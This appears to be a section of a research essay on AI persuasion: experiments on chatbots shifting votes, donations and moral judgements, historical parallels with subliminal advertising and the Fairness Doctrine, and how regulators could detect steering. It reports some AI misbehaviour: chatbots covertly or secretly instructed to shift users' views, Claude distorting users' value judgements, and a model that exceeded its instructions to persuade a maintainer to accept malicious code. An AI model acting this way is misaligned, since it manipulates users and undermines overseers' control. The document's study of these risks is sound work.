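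A superhuman persuader changes minds more effectively than the best human persuaders under the same conditions, so whether these models qualify depends on whether the AI and the humans must respond at the same speed. For policy, it matters more that users get the fast version, because slowing the AI down removed about 30% of its effect. A regulator could easily check compliance with a cap on reply length, but a cap would also cut short many useful explanations.

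The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. Giving a few pence is very different from giving up half an inheritance. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on actions.

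Most of the change in opinion also faded. In September 2026 the AISI researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

### Voters in three countries

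In December 2025 *Nature* published experiments in which David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned voters in real elections to chat with an AI that promoted one side or the other (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that before the 2024 American presidential election, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of political adverts that other researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. In the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025, the shift was about 10 points.

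The team also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Support among sceptics rose by nearly 15 points when the chatbot argued for the measure, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The AI may have changed opinions more on psychedelics than on Donald Trump because Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, while most had probably thought much less about psychedelics.

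### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, people had a conversation designed only to persuade them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

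The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If opinions follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of it. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points on a 100-point scale. The two effects are then

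0.034 × 25 ≈ 0.9 points and 0.36 × 25 = 9 points

so the open conversation did between ten and eleven times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, Kalla puts the effects at 1 and 21 percentage points. The gap may be wider on that measure because a small push rarely carries anyone from opposing a policy to supporting it, while a larger push can carry many.

Chance can't explain the difference. If the three groups were the same size, each had about 1,053 people, and the margin of error on a comparison between two of them would be at most about

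1.96 × √(2/1,053) ≈ 0.085 standard deviations

The covert effect could therefore be zero or several times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to 0.36.

The most obvious explanation for the tenfold gap is that the covert chatbot exposed people to less persuasion. Most people rarely discuss an economic policy with a chatbot, so it had few chances to bring the policy up, and it could add only a remark or two without being noticed. The open conversation could use the kind of dense argument that worked well in the AISI study. Any early effects of the covert chatbot would also have had weeks to fade.

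Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. His result also counts against Barnes's prediction that AI would gain its influence from the time it spends with people. But his conclusion applies less well to people who are thinking about their values. The woman with doubts about meat raises the subject herself and asks for arguments, which gives a company that wanted to influence her an opportunity to do so.

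### Why persuasion is hard to find outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for real-world effects and found almost none. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts before the midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. The five influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, run from several countries, also failed. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

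Tadepalli blames attention. Participants in an experiment have agreed to read long messages, and he calls this "easy-mode persuasion". He cites a campaign whose chatbots texted voters and got a reply from 1.7% of them. Only 10 to 20% of those who replied kept the conversation going for an hour or more. Suppose the campaign had texted 100,000 people and the AI had moved every one of the 1,700 who answered by 13 points, as in the AISI study. The average shift among the voters it targeted would be

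1,700 × 13 / 100,000 ≈ 0.2 points

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people to listen is harder than persuading them once they do. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest, even though generating a chatbot's messages costs almost nothing, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

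People can also choose which chatbot to use, and would probably switch to a competitor if one kept arguing with them about politics. In the United States, politicians increasingly describe chatbots as partisan, which seems to make people more resistant to persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and those who saw it argued back more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive aim makes it less persuasive, while labels that say only that an AI wrote the message do not.

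Without a warning, people may not challenge AI enough. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they came from a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought its position was fixed, and the AI persuaded them more.

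Competing messages may also cancel out. If both parties use equally good chatbots, each could offset much of the other's effect and leave the vote roughly unchanged. This protection depends on the two sides having similar access to voters, and nobody pays for chatbots to argue for hen welfare on the scale at which the meat industry advertises. It also fails if most assistants lean the same way, as the six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested did.

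Finally, Tadepalli may be looking in the wrong places. Polls miss for many reasons, so a four-point error is weak evidence about AI. Most of the $187 million bought adverts, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with AI was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI. AI did persuade people outside the laboratory in the Reddit experiment, though they had asked for opposing arguments. Influence on a few well-placed people wouldn't show up in an election result. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test in which a model went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code.

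Tadepalli's evidence is strong against the fear that anyone with a good model can already swing an election by messaging strangers. We can infer much less from it about the assistants that people choose to consult. Those assistants already have their users' attention, and a gradual shift across all those users would produce no late swing for pollsters to notice.

### From policy opinions to moral judgements

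Almost all these studies asked about policies or candidates, and opinions on policy depend on facts as well as values. Someone may stop supporting longer prison sentences because an AI tells her that they don't reduce crime, though she cares about safety as much as before. The AISI results suggest that much of the measured change came from changes in factual beliefs rather than values, since opinions shifted more when the AI made more factual claims.

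AI might therefore have less effect on values, since facts do less to settle disagreements about them. But in the *Nature* study, chatbots that were not allowed to use facts and evidence still kept some of their influence, though less than half. The contrast between Trump and psychedelics also suggests that AI would move a lifelong religious commitment much less than a view on something people have barely considered, such as the rights of digital minds. A society could lock in its first answer to such a question before many people had thought about it.

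*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* tested moral judgements directly, though on only 53 people, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to push their ratings towards the other end of the scale, and four with a neutral chatbot.

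When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 participants, the rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 at the follow-up. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one was trying to persuade them.

The study's design leaves some doubt about these figures. When people answer the same question twice, extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle without any persuasion. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, which would look the same as this drift, and the control cases started near the middle, where drift wouldn't show. The researchers say further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have been a better test. The conversations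 also had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Someone who now thinks favouritism is less wrong but would punish it just as harshly may not have changed her values much.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. People trusted human advisers more than AI but followed both equally. An AI that had just given poor, irrelevant advice was as persuasive as one that had given good advice. In the last study, the AI gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons persuaded people no more than none, though absurd ones may have made them less likely to follow the advice.

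This is a worse sign for reflection than a large shift in opinion would be. If the reasons had changed people's minds, people could have passed them on or later found fault with them. Landes and colleagues think people instead judged whether each piece of advice seemed good enough. The dilemmas in the study were minor, however, and people may want better reasons before they change their diet or leave a church.

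*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 participants across 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. They did so especially when the advice appealed to duties and rules rather than the best overall outcome.

### Distorted value judgements in real conversations

Experiments can show how AI can affect people's judgements, but not how often it does. *Who's in Charge?*, which researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions released in January 2026, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. To protect privacy, the researchers used an AI tool to rate and summarise the conversations.

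The researchers rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality, value judgements or actions. They considered a value judgement distorted if it wasn't authentic to the person's own values. In one of their examples, someone who cares about a forest is pressured by an AI without realizing it, and comes to think that economic needs should override the forest's protection. Transcripts rarely show what a user really values, so the researchers looked for signs of risk, such as a user handing a moral judgement over to the AI.

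Severe potential to distort reality was the most common type of severe case, appearing in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Severe potential to distort value judgements was rarer. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 severe cases daily.

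In some of these conversations, Claude declared a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what mattered to the user. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Some of these users later regretted sending them, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common, particularly after May 2025. This may reflect a change in who leaves ratings or in how much people trust AI, but the study can't identify the cause. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that real people sometimes reward harmful replies, as Williams and colleagues' simulated users did.

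The method can find a user who asks the AI to decide what is right, but it would probably miss a chatbot that left out some of the studies about hens, because that conversation would look like any other. It also rated conversations one at a time, so it couldn't detect changes in a person's values over months, and it covered only one company's assistant. Its low rates are therefore reassuring about open deference but provide little evidence about hidden steering.

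### Long-term use of companion bots

There is least evidence on the companion bots that worried Barnes. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises a long-running randomised trial in which Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. This had some effect on how attached users became, while personalising the chatbot had no effect on their social and emotional health. These outcomes don't measure whether users' values changed.

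The other studies are an imperfect guide to companions. The persuaders in the AISI study were strangers to the people they talked to, and its researchers note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. They also list repeated conversation as an open question. Suppose one conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, about as much as Hackenburg and colleagues found with GPT-4o. If a new conversation each month worked as well as the first, the total would approach

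10 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points

People might instead tire of the subject and learn to ignore it, in which case the total would stay near 10 or fall. Kalla's eight-week study gives some reason to expect weak effects, but his chatbot had to hide what it was doing, and he didn't test a companion chatbot that its users loved or were afraid to disappoint.

### Results that would change the case for safeguards

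The most informative next step would be a version of Kalla's experiment that uses companion bots and measures changes in values. Volunteers would agree to use a companion for a year, knowing that it might try to influence them but not on what subject or in which direction. If their values moved as little as his participants' views on economic policy, the case for limits on everyone's use of AI would be much weaker. A shift of a few tenths of a standard deviation that was still present six months after they stopped using the companion would strengthen that case considerably, especially if they couldn't explain why they had changed their minds.

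Researchers should also report whose views changed. An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could mean that everyone's views shifted a little, or that one person in ten shifted by 0.34 and nobody else changed. If lonely or dependent users accounted for most of the change, strict rules for companion apps would make sense even though the average was tiny.

Small effects on individuals may matter if they all go the same way. In a country with 100 million voters, a shift of one percentage point is a million people, and an assistant that most voters used could cause a shift of that size without changing any one person very much. The case for audits and a public register of instructions would be stronger if evidence showed that the main assistants share a lean on moral questions or that their answers follow their owners' interests, and weaker if it showed that their influences differ and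 largely cancel out.

The case for disclosure would be stronger if telling people a chatbot's instructions led them to examine its reasons more carefully. If it only made them trust the chatbot less, they would also reject its good arguments. Researchers could test this on moral questions by repeating the last of Landes and colleagues' studies, this time showing participants the chatbot's instructions, and checking whether good reasons began to persuade them more than no reasons did.

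## Lessons from subliminal advertising and broadcast fairness rules

People who want to limit AI persuasion can learn from two older broadcasting rules, though chatbots differ from broadcasting in important ways. In 1957 an American market researcher claimed he could make people buy things with messages they couldn't see, and broadcasters soon banned the technique. From 1949 to 1987 the United States also required radio and television stations to air opposing views, a rule that caused decades of conflict.

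### Vicary's popcorn experiment

At a press conference in New York on 12 September 1957, James Vicary said he had equipped a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, with a tachistoscope, a device that shows an image too briefly for anyone to notice. He said it had flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" over the film every five seconds for six weeks, for 1/3,000 of a second each time. By his account, 45,699 people had attended, popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. Messaris (2013), in *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research*, reports that the historian Charles Acland thinks the attendance figure may have been a "wild estimate". Vicary also had no control group, so even genuine figures couldn't have shown whether sales rose because of the messages or because of something else, such as hot weather or a popular film.

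The press believed him. The *Nation* called subliminal advertising the most alarming discovery since the Gatling gun, and the *Christian Century* advised readers to buy only brands that swore not to use it. People soon feared that it could influence beliefs as well as purchases. According to a history in Fairleigh Dickinson University's magazine, Norman Cousins asked in the *Saturday Review* why a device that sold popcorn couldn't also sell politicians. A year later Aldous Huxley imagined dictators putting subliminal projectors in schools and hospitals. About 20 members of Congress wrote to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) reported that some citizens feared the technique could "brainwash" Americans with foreign ideologies.

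Demonstrations were much less impressive. A television station in Bangor, Maine, hid the words "WRITE W-TWO" in one frame out of 250 during half of its film programmes to see whether viewers would send more letters. Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking* reported that after two months the station's president couldn't tell whether the message had any effect. In January 1958 (the date is from First Things' *Eat Popcorn*), Vicary flashed "Eat Popcorn" at an audience of members of Congress, officials and reporters. The best-remembered response was a joke about wanting a hot dog, which Appel retells in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*.

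In 1962 Vicary told *Advertising Age* that the invention was a "gimmick", that he had collected too little data to mean anything, and that his company had done no research beyond what it needed to file a patent. *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992) traces how the story persisted after this admission.

### The bans

Broadcasters acted before the admission. In November 1957 their trade association asked some 300 stations not to use the technique, and in June 1958 the association and the national networks banned it. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* suggests that advertisers felt free to denounce a method that apparently didn't work. Denouncing it also helped repair their image after Vance Packard accused them of exploiting psychology in his bestseller *The Hidden Persuaders*. Another history, *The Subliminal*, similarly says that broadcasters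 feared the stigma more than they valued any gain in sales.

Britain and Australia banned subliminal adverts outright. Britain's current broadcasting law, the Communications Act 2003, covers any technique that influences people's minds without their being fully aware of what has happened. Read literally, this wording would include much more than hidden images.

Congress passed no law against subliminal advertising, but in January 1974, after complaints about an advert that some stations had shown, the FCC declared subliminal techniques contrary to the public interest. Its manual for broadcasters, quoted on a University of Michigan page, says this applies "regardless of whether it is effective", because the broadcaster intends to deceive. The FCC therefore did not have to show that a message had changed anyone's behaviour. The EU's ban on subliminal AI, by contrast, requires proof of harm.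 FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* shows that the federal rules still listed the 1974 notice in 2025.

### What subliminal cues can do

People can respond to things they don't consciously see. The psychologist Norman Dixon reviewed the research and agreed, but found no valid published evidence that anyone could use such responses for brainwashing. The best-documented effects are small and brief, and they appear in highly artificial conditions.

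Evidence from settings that resemble advertising is weaker still. The encyclopedia entry *Advertising, Subliminal* describes how Del Hawkins reported an effect in 1970, failed to reproduce it with Sharon Beatty in 1989, and retracted the claim. Charles Trappey combined the available studies in 1996 and found that subliminal adverts made a negligible difference.

Other researchers think the sceptics went too far. An article from the Center for Inquiry (1999) argued that subliminal persuasion might not be as far-fetched as some had supposed, and Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* reports that it can work in certain circumstances. In a 2006 experiment, for example, the psychologist Johan Karremans and his colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea on a screen. Thirsty people became more likely to choose that drink, but people who weren't thirsty did not. Vicary may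 therefore have been roughly right when he said in 1957 that his messages would reach only viewers who were already receptive. But influencing a thirsty person's choice of drink is a much smaller effect than changing her politics or religion.

Messaris asks whether a hidden message works better than the same message in plain view, a question most of this research leaves out. He cites a video game experiment in which obvious product placement made a brand easier to remember and no less appealing. Kalla's covert chatbot likewise had far less effect than one openly persuasive conversation. A law that covers only hidden influence may therefore miss the more powerful, open kind.

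### How the Fairness Doctrine worked

American broadcasters need a licence because two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other. The FCC treated licence holders as trustees for the public, and in the early 1940s it forbade them to editorialise. In 1949 it replaced this ban with the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to devote a reasonable share of their airtime to controversial issues of public importance and to give contrasting views on those issues a reasonable chance to be heard.

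Stations could choose the issues, format and speakers they used to meet these duties, and opponents had no general right to reply. But if a station attacked someone's character while discussing a public issue, that person could demand time to answer. From 1963, stations also had to air opposing views for free if nobody would pay for the airtime.

A listener who thought a station was one-sided could complain to the FCC, which might ask the station to explain itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Fairness Doctrine* says the FCC considered whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith, and did not judge which side was right. The commission could order the station to provide airtime or, in the worst cases, take away its licence.

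The fairness doctrine reached the Supreme Court in a case about a small radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. In November 1964 the station broadcast an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply. The owner offered to sell him 15 minutes for $7.50, the price Hargis had paid, but the FCC ordered the station to give him the time for free.

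In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Court upheld the order by eight votes to none. It reasoned that the government could make licence holders share frequencies because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies, and that listeners' rights came before broadcasters' rights. The station had argued that such duties would lead broadcasters to avoid controversy. The Court thought this speculative, but said it would reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced coverage.

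### Complaints as a political weapon

The justices didn't know how the case had come about. Hazlett and Sosa (1998), in *"Chilling" the Internet?*, report that the Democratic National Committee had ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance, monitored right-wing radio, alerted Cook to the broadcast and helped him to complain. Bill Ruder, an official in President Kennedy's administration, later said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found their programmes too expensive. By the 1964 election, the campaign had sent 1,035 letters to stations and won 1,678 hours of free time. Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, instead give a figure of about 1,700 free broadcasts, which could amount to far fewer hours.

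Richard Nixon's staff used the fairness doctrine against the television networks. His aide Charles Colson called the chairman or president of CBS about once a month, and the Republican National Committee filed a fairness complaint against the network. In 1973 CBS stopped broadcasting analysis immediately after presidential speeches. It denied giving in to pressure, and it resumed the practice some months later. Both of these histories argue against regulating speech online, and their cases were chosen to support that argument. Still, the cases involve both parties, and they show that a threat could be enough to influence broadcasters without an FCC ruling.

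At the Red Lion prices, a station earned $15 if it sold two quarter-hours to preachers whom nobody challenged, but $7.50, before legal fees, if it sold one to Hargis and had to give the other to Cook. A campaign for a bottle-recycling law in California made the cost to stations much higher. When the drinks industry prepared adverts against the law, the campaigners wired 500 stations to demand two free minutes for every minute of adverts. A station that agreed would have earned a third of its usual rate for the time. Two-thirds of the stations refused the industry's adverts, so listeners heard less from both sides.

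### Repeal and what followed

The FCC concluded in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged the programmes it was meant to encourage. When the FCC acted against stations, it was usually for covering an issue one-sidedly and rarely for ignoring public issues, so stations were safest avoiding those issues. The CBS newsman Dan Rather testified that when he was a young reporter at a radio station owned by a Houston newspaper, his colleagues in radio worried about the FCC while those on the paper did not.

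A federal appeals court ruled in 1986 that Congress had not written the fairness doctrine into law, which left the FCC free to drop it. The FCC did so in 1987, in a case about a television station in Syracuse, New York. It said that cable and other new media had made the scarcity argument obsolete. The rules on personal attacks and political endorsements lasted until 2000.

Radio stations then aired more talk and news. In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, Hazlett and Sosa (1997) used industry data to show that informational formats began to gain on others around 1987, and took this as evidence that the doctrine had held them back. Their case is stronger because stations aired more talk even though the FCC had stopped expecting them, in 1981, to devote a share of their time (8% for AM, 6% for FM) to non-entertainment programming.

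At about the same time, however, music was moving to FM, which sounded better, and AM stations needed something to replace it. Satellites had made national programmes cheap to distribute, and Rush Limbaugh's conservative talk show went national in 1988. No comparable country or group of stations kept the doctrine, so the data can't show how much of the growth the repeal caused. The data also count formats rather than opinions, so five talk stations that all agree would add to a city's total of informational radio without necessarily improving debate there.

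Conservative hosts came to dominate talk radio, and according to the Pew Research Center some later warned that a revived fairness doctrine would silence them. The repeal probably made their shows easier to carry, since stations no longer had to find and pay for a reply. It explains less about partisan cable news, because the doctrine had never applied to cable. The legal scholar Gregory Magarian is one of the few who still regret the general retreat from such rules. In *Substantive Media Regulation* (2008), he criticizes regulators and the Supreme Court for putting the market ahead of public policy.

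### Equal time and sponsorship identification

The equal-time rule, which people often confuse with the Fairness Doctrine, is still in force. It requires a station that lets one candidate for office use its airtime to offer the same opportunity to that candidate's rivals, though news coverage is exempt. The rule is narrower than the Fairness Doctrine and easier to apply, because the rivals are listed on the ballot, whereas the Fairness Doctrine required someone to decide which views on subjects such as nuclear power or diet deserved a hearing.

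Since 1927, before either the FCC or the Fairness Doctrine existed, American law has required broadcasters to say who paid for what they air. The FCC states the principle behind sponsorship identification as "listeners are entitled to know by whom they are being persuaded". A station may broadcast sponsored material as long as it names the sponsor, so nobody has to judge whether the material is fair. This helps explain why the rule has outlasted the Fairness Doctrine.

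| Rule | What a regulator has to decide | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on subliminal techniques | Whether a broadcaster hid a message | Still in force, with few cases |
| Fairness Doctrine | Whether an issue matters and which views on it deserve time | Repealed in 1987 |
| Equal time | Whether a candidate appeared and whether rivals got the same offer | Still in force |
| Sponsorship identification | Whether someone paid and whether the station said so | Still in force |

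A sponsorship disclosure rule can stay in force without working well. The FCC's *Broadcast radio and television*, a chapter of a 2011 report, describes stations that ran news stories for sponsors without telling viewers. Investigators usually needed written proof of the deal, which was hard to get. The basic fine was $4,000, and most cable programmes were exempt. Companies also supplied stations with free publicity videos that looked like news reports. Fox argued that it didn't have to label these because nobody had paid it to show them.

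### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot company that hides a meat producer's payment is much like a station that hides a sponsor. The payment leaves a contract and a bank record, so a court can establish it without ruling on how hens should be treated. But the fine would have to be far larger than $4,000, which OpenAI would earn in about 21 minutes at the $100 million a year that ChatGPT's adverts reportedly reached early on. The Fox dispute also points to a gap. A duty copied from broadcasting would not cover a chatbot that promotes its owner's views without payment, though a register of instructions would.

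The case for a chatbot version of the Fairness Doctrine is much weaker. The original doctrine's legal basis was the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, and the Supreme Court found no such scarcity on the internet in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). A user can open a rival chatbot in seconds. As a different basis, the media scholar Philip Napoli has proposed treating the combined data of internet users as a public resource like the airwaves, but no court had tested the idea when Samples and Matzko described it. The six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested did influence people in similar ways, but models from a hundred companies could do the same, so the scarcity argument doesn't fit the problem well.

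One objection to the old doctrine was that stations lost money when they gave away airtime. That objection is much weaker for chatbots, which can add a paragraph on the other side at almost no cost. But the legal risk would remain. A company worried about complaints could have its model refuse to discuss abortion or animal farming at all, just as stations dropped both sides of the bottle debate. The woman with doubts about meat would then get no advice instead of fairer advice. To prevent this, a balance rule would have to count refusals as failures, and an American company would probably object that the government was forcing it to speak.

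Chatbots are also harder to monitor than broadcasts. The Democrats could catch Hargis because anyone with a radio could hear him, but a chatbot's answer reaches one person, who may not realise that it left something out. A regulator could pose as a user, but would miss answers that depend on months of someone's private history. Reading real conversations would solve this problem but seriously invade users' privacy, since officials would see what people had confided about their faith and their marriages.

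The political history is the strongest reason for caution. An agency that decides which moral views a chatbot must present would give the party in power a reason to pressure the company, as Colson did when he telephoned CBS. Finnveden's consistency rule for campaign chatbots avoids this danger better than a balance rule would, because an inspector can apply it without deciding which views deserve a hearing. Equal time has the same advantage, but only because elections produce a list of candidates, and there is no comparable list of views on a moral question such as how to treat hens.

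### Banning a technique early

Societies gave up almost nothing by banning subliminal advertising, because the technique barely worked and hardly anyone used it. Messaris argues that American audiences have probably seen no truly subliminal adverts since Vicary's day, partly because an ordinary film or television frame lasts long enough to notice. Few people had a reason to evade the bans, so the fact that they have lasted is weak evidence that a ban on effective persuasion would hold.

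In *A virtual social H‐bomb*, Fullerton (2010) calls many of the 1957 reactions to subliminal advertising fearful and "wildly overblown". A critic of AI safeguards could say the same about today's fears, but the evidence on AI persuasion is much better than Vicary's claims, which he made while selling a product and without publishing data. It is still uncertain whether the effects of AI persuasion last and extend to values.

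Lawmakers don't always need to settle such questions first. Weak evidence was enough to justify the subliminal bans because they took so little from anyone. The Fairness Doctrine needed a much stronger justification, since it affected programmes that stations and listeners cared about. By this standard, the narrow ban on belief-change objectives is easier to defend than the broad one, because most companies that sell assistants could comply with it without changing their product.

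This also gives lawmakers a reason to act soon. In 1957 no broadcaster's income depended on hidden messages, and Vicary himself said he would welcome reasonable regulation. But large companies had already built their businesses on addictive design when the European Commission decided against switching it off by default. If political consultants and advertisers come to rely on AI trained to change beliefs, they will defend it much harder than anyone defended subliminal advertising.

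An early ban can still target the wrong thing. The subliminal bans left ordinary advertising alone, including the methods that Packard had attacked. They also didn't reassure people. *The Answer is No*, Rogers and Seiler's survey of advertising professionals, noted that at least three-quarters of American adults believed advertisers used subliminal adverts. A law against AI that influences people below the level of awareness would be popular and easy to pass, but it wouldn't cover a chatbot that persuades people with dozens of claims they can read.

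## Can limits hold when persuasive AI is everywhere?

A ban on AI trained to change beliefs would be harder to maintain than the bans on subliminal advertising, because the training works and companies, political parties and churches could all gain from it. Even if everyone agreed on what the ban covered, a regulator would still need to find violators and be able to stop them.

### What a regulator could inspect

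Suppose a regulator suspects that a chatbot company is steering its users towards eating chicken. It could look at five kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | Which conversations the developer trained on, and how the model changed | Training that the developer didn't record, or that another company did later |
| Reward targets | A score for moving people towards a position | Targets that reward influence indirectly |
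| Instructions | An order to play down studies about hens | Habits the model learned in training |
| Samples of conversations | Threats, guilt trips and false claims | Omissions, rare cases and gradual influence over months |
| Consistency across users | An assistant that tells farmers and vegetarians opposite things | A slant that is the same for everybody |

Reward targets are the most useful of these to inspect, because an objective to change beliefs is a written rule. But a company could instead reward its assistant for something that users' beliefs affect, such as how much chicken they order afterwards, and an inspector might mistake this for an ordinary sales target. Training records also wouldn't show whether a system drafts a dozen replies and sends the most persuasive one, since that selection happens after training, so the inspector would also need the code that runs the live service.

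Disclosure laws don't yet require developers to reveal much about what they rewarded a model for in training or what instructions it follows. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must address, including who owns the data, how much there is and whether the developer used synthetic data. None of the 12 covers rewards or instructions.

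Reading conversations is a poor way to find rare abuse. If an assistant manipulates people in one conversation out of 10,000, the probability that a random sample of 1,000 contains no such case is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

The regulator would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including even one, and its staff would still have to recognise it. They could concentrate on lonely or dependent users, but finding those users would mean searching people's private chats.

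A company could evade any one of these checks more easily than all of them together. An assistant that gives everyone the same slanted answer passes the consistency test, but its instructions or training reward may reveal the source of the slant. Companies can still falsify records, so penalizing falsification and protecting staff who report it would probably achieve more than reading extra conversations.

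### Large providers, downloadable models and foreign operators

These checks work only on a company that the regulator can find and punish. The largest providers are easy to find, and they have offices, bank accounts and a great deal to lose. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated lawsuits that eight American states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the claims resemble those that Meta had settled in August, though the states may still lose.

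Someone who downloads a model can retrain it at home without keeping any records, and its developer can't take it back. Influence campaigns are also cheap to run. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, describes an experiment called CounterCloud, in which an automated system collected articles, wrote rebuttals under the names of invented journalists and added fake comments for $400 a month. A man who uses a retrained model to write letters urging his sister to leave her church would be even harder to catch. The state would have to search his computer, and few people would want it to have that power over family arguments.

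A regulator could instead put duties on the platforms that such operators need to reach an audience, but the record so far is discouraging. Şimşek cites a one-month study of TikTok that found 354 automated accounts, which had published more than 43,000 mostly AI-made posts and drawn about 4.5 billion views. TikTok had labelled less than 1.38% of the relevant content as AI-generated. The view counts also weaken the argument that small operators can't get attention, although much of this activity was commercial, and watching a video is very different from confiding in a companion bot.

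Foreign operators can ignore a fine if they have no property in the country. A government could have their apps removed from app stores, but determined users would find another way to get them. Limits will therefore hold best for the assistants that most people use every day, which are also the best placed to change someone's values. A law that covered only the providers of these assistants would still be worth having.

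### Christiano and Dai on AI defenders

Where regulators can't reach the sender, the recipient's own AI might protect him. In a separate debate with Dai about this possibility, Christiano expects that automated systems will read most messages before a person does and warn him what effect each is meant to have. Christiano thinks this could work because a manipulator picks a message by predicting that it will make the target do something for reasons the target wouldn't endorse, and a defender equally good at prediction can foresee the same effect. The defender could then block the message or explain the mistake it invites. If the message was a threat, the defender could help the target stick to whatever policy on threats he prefers.

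Christiano would also make strangers pay for attention. They would leave a deposit or accept legal liability for any harm that the reader would recognise on reflection. This could deter manipulation even if the defender seldom caught it. Suppose a manipulative message earns its sender £2 on average, and the reader's AI later exposes one in 20. Manipulation stops being profitable once the deposit exceeds

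£2 / 0.05 = £40

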